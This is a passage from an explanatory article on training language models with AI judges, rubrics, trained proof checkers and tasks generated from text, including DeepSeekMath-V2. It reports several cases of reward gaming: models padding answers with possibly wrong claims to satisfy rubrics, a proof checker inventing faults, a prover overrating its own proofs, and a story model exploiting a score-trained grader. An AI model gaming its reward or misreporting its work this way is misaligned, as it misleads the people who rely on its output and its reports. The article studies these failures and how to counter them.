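The training judge's mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. It gave credit when an answer met only part of a compound criterion (as the lenient judge does in the table), when the answer only implied what was required, or when it addressed the right topic without making the required point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

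Even an accurate judge can't penalise faults that the rubric doesn't cover. After training with the stronger judge, the reference judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubrics and the original model when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this is because the rubrics mostly reward answers for including particular content. A model can satisfy such a rubric by adding claims, any of which may be wrong. Their evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and the reference judges were also AI models.

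They also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting other judges. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers then measure the probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. Within each run, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference judges' scores, and it peaked within 100 steps of when those scores did.

Other papers study these weaknesses or try to repair them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in an AI judge so that they can see when a model starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model doesn't train against a fixed rubric. This may make the rubric harder to game, but it can't add a requirement that nobody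 thought of. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubric before training starts.

### A model trained to check proofs

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, went further and trained a model to be the judge. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that could find faults in a proof without an official solution, since research problems don't come with one. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample. The mathematicians gave 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fundamental flaw.

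The checker read each proof, listed its faults and gave a score. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the mathematician's, so it earned 0.5 for giving 1 to a proof the mathematician had scored 0.5. It could therefore earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the faults. To prevent this, the mathematicians also rated a set of the checker's reports, and DeepSeek trained a second checker on these ratings to judge whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. Multiplying the first checker's reward by the second checker's rating raised the average quality of the first checker's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. The second checker produced these quality figures, so they aren't independent evidence of improvement.

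DeepSeek then used the checker to train a model to write proofs. When asked to assess its own work, the writer tended to call it correct even if the checker easily found flaws. So the developers rewarded honest self-assessment too:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is high when the writer's mark for its own proof matches the checker's and the faults it reports are real. If a proof deserves 0, a writer that admits this can earn 0.24, while one that claims the proof is perfect earns nothing. If the proof deserves 0.5, the writer can earn 0.62 by assessing it accurately and at most 0.50 by overrating it. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

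As the writer improved, the mathematicians found it harder to find its mistakes and took longer to score its proofs. DeepSeek first gave them several of the checker's reports on each proof to work from, and later automated the labelling. The checker examined each proof many times, and the second checker voted on whether the reported faults were real. If the second checker upheld enough of the reports that gave the lowest mark, the proof got that mark. If no real fault turned up, the proof got 1. The system discarded unclear cases or sent them to people. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the mathematicians' labels entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

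Repeated checking works for faults that the checker sometimes notices. If it notices a fault 5% of the time, all 64 attempts will miss it only about 4% of the time. If it notices a fault 1% of the time, they will all miss it 53% of the time. If it never notices the fault, training on automatic labels would teach both models that proofs with that fault are correct.

The best evidence that this didn't happen on a large scale comes from mathematicians, who graded the final model's best proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, where the best human score was 90. These results took heavy computing, starting with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 reports on each proof. They also come from competitions, where the problems have known solutions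 and many people can recognise a correct proof, so a blind spot about research mathematics might not have shown up.

### Making checkable tasks from ordinary text

Proofs at least have a standard of correctness that experts share. In law, medicine and agriculture much of what people know is in prose, which a program can't mark. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-to-Verification*, turned such prose into questions with answer keys, without any human labelling:

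1. A language model extracts things and the relations between them from a collection of text.
2. Software picks a chain of three things and two relations, such as metformin, which treats type 2 diabetes, which can damage the retina.
3. It hides one of the three, and a language model writes the rest as a question: "Metformin treats ____, which can damage the retina."
4. A program compares the model's answer with the hidden name.

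A model also wrote a checklist for the reasoning behind each answer, adapting general criteria that the researchers had based on how American school exams are marked. A correct answer earned 6 points, and tidy formatting earned up to 0.75. Reasoning that met the checklist earned up to 1 more point, but only if the answer was correct, so a persuasive argument for a wrong answer earned no checklist points.

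Yuan and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B using 20 to 40 megabytes of text in each field and compared it with the version that Qwen's developers had post-trained. The new model had higher average scores in agriculture (78.1% against 69.1%), law (68.5% against 66.3%) and medicine (83.0% against 79.0%). It was slightly worse at mathematics, scoring 74.6% against 76.3% on MATH-500.

If the source text is out of date or the extracting model misreads it, the hidden answer will be wrong and the program will reject the correct one. It may also reject "diabetes" because the hidden answer is "type 2 diabetes". Many of the tests were exam questions, so the results show that the model got better at recalling and connecting facts, but not that it would give better legal advice, which depends on judgements that a lawyer's text may never state.

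*From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for languages with little specialist material. A model selects a phrase from an English passage, a program confirms that the phrase occurs there and hides it, and the model writes plausible wrong options. Another step translates the question or mixes the languages, for example by putting Korean options under an English passage. The answer key stays the same, so nobody has to write or mark anything in Korean.

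The table shows average scores on cybersecurity tests for SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. All three versions also trained on general reasoning tasks.

| Language of the test | No cybersecurity tasks | Translated tasks | English, translated and mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 50.2% | 58.5% | 61.5% |
| Hindi | 51.3% | 59.9% | 61.5% |
| Japanese | 59.2% | 60.6% | 61.8% |
| Swahili | 40.6% | 42.0% | 42.8% |

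Mixing languages helped in every case, but the total gain was about ten points in Hindi and only two in Swahili. The method helps a model use what it learned in English, which presumably works less well when the model barely understands the other language. A multiple-choice score also does not measure whether the model writes natural Swahili.

The program confirms that the hidden phrase came from the passage, but not that every other option is wrong. If a model writes a distractor that also fits the gap, the question will have a faulty answer key, like those that engineers and mathematicians found in hand-written tests.

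### Getting more from a few expert judgements

Short stories and research plans have no known correct answer to grade against. Ye and Benton studied how well a model can be trained on such tasks with only a few expert opinions. They trained a model against a cheap AI grader and paused when the expert's opinion of the work began to fall or after a fixed number of steps. They then collected new written feedback from the expert and used it to improve the grader before resuming training.

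Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI alignment research. In both cases the "expert" was a stronger Claude model that could judge every answer. Training directly on its scores took on the order of 100,000 judgements. The percentages below treat the improvement from that training as 100% and show how much of it each other method achieved with fewer expert judgements.

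| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap grader with a basic prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Expert feedback turned into a rubric for the grader | 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Grader trained on the expert's written feedback | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The expert's written comments mattered more than the numerical scores. When Ye and Benton trained a grader only on the scores, the story-writing model learned to exploit it within 200 steps after every update, even though they had used as many judgements as in the successful run that used the most. A grader that learned from comments alone did as well as one that had both. A score of 60 doesn't show whether a story lost points for its plot or its prose, so a grader trained only on scores can easily attribute them to the wrong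 feature.

A prompted grader performed no differently when its examples were chosen from the answers on which it was least certain or disagreed most with the expert. In OpenAI's mathematics experiment, by contrast, each label on a deceptive solution was worth 2.6 ordinary labels. The prompted grader could take in only five to ten examples at a time, which may have limited how much careful selection could help.

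If an expert at $111 an hour spent 15 minutes on each judgement, 100,000 judgements would cost $2.8 million and a twentieth of them $139,000. Writing a detailed critique as well would take longer, so the real saving would be smaller. A Claude model may also be easier than a human expert for another language model to imitate, for much the same reason that OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments may overstate how well weak supervisors work. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and they acknowledge that a model's preferences simplify those of real experts.

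Comments can also directly help the model being trained. In Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, an AI judge wrote a critique of each failed attempt. The model then read its failures and the critiques and tried again. When nearly all the original attempts had failed, a successful rewrite replaced one of them. This gives GRPO something to reinforce where the model would otherwise learn nothing. On tests of chat and writing judged by GPT-4o, ordinary training needed about 2.2 times as many steps to reach the same scores as this method. Each step of the method involves extra attempts, so the reduction in computing is smaller.

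### AI critiques for human judges

A developer can also keep the human judge and have an AI point out possible faults. Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* describes a way to measure whether this works. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a real answer. They then show a judge either the original or the flawed version, with or without AI help, and see whether the judge finds the flaw. Because the researchers know where the flaw is, they can score judges on work too difficult to mark in the ordinary way.

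Leike reports that people found more flaws in summaries when they read AI critiques, whether a model or a person had written the summary and whether or not someone had planted a flaw. In 2023 he described the effect as still fairly subtle. The planted flaws may have been too easy to find, since the people who wrote them couldn't always hide them. An audience member also warned that an AI assistant might recognise that someone had altered the text without understanding what was wrong with it.

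The number of flaws found is an incomplete measure of an AI's critiques, because they also contain false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are flawed, and the AI points out the flaw in eight of them but also objects to 30 of the 90 sound ones. If the judge confirms all eight real flaws and believes one in five of the false objections, she will reject eight flawed answers and six sound ones. A trial that counted only the flaws found would look successful, although over 40% of her rejections were mistakes. This is a realistic concern, since DeepSeek's proof checker invented faults until its developers trained it not to.

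False alarms do less harm when the judge can test an objection. A programmer told that a certain input will crash the program can try that input. The judges of the Open Proof Corpus could similarly check o4-mini's lists of possible flaws against the proofs. But a reader told that a story's ending is unearned can only agree or disagree.

### Which limits the substitutes ease

| Substitute | Price | Availability of experts | Validity | What people still do |
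|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge with general principles | much lower | eased only where the model knows the subject | not improved | write principles, audit verdicts |
| AI judge with rubrics | lower | eased, since one rubric serves many attempts | improved for the listed criteria | write reference answers or rubrics |
| Trained proof checker | lower after the first rounds | eased for competition proofs | supported by experts' marks | score early proofs and reports, grade final results |
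| Tasks made from text | much lower | eased for recorded facts | no better than the text | choose sources, test the model |
| Grader trained on written feedback | perhaps 3 to 20 times lower | eased in proportion | no better than the expert | write feedback at each stage |
| AI critiques for human judges | may save time | may let less expert judges do more | improved where the judge can test an objection | give every verdict |

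Every substitute except the last clearly reduces price. The methods improve availability less, because someone with the right knowledge still has to do the work, even if it is done earlier or spread over more attempts. A hospital that can't find a specialist in a rare disease can't get a good reference answer from one, unless the specialist has already written it down.

Judgements become more valid only when something outside the training loop can expose mistakes. In these trials, that check was a mathematician's marks, a multiple-choice answer key or a separate panel of judges. The panel is the weakest check because its members may share the training judge's errors. For counselling, legal strategy or fiction, the available check is usually another opinion. A developer who replaces that opinion with a model's makes the judgement cheaper but doesn't learn whether it was right.
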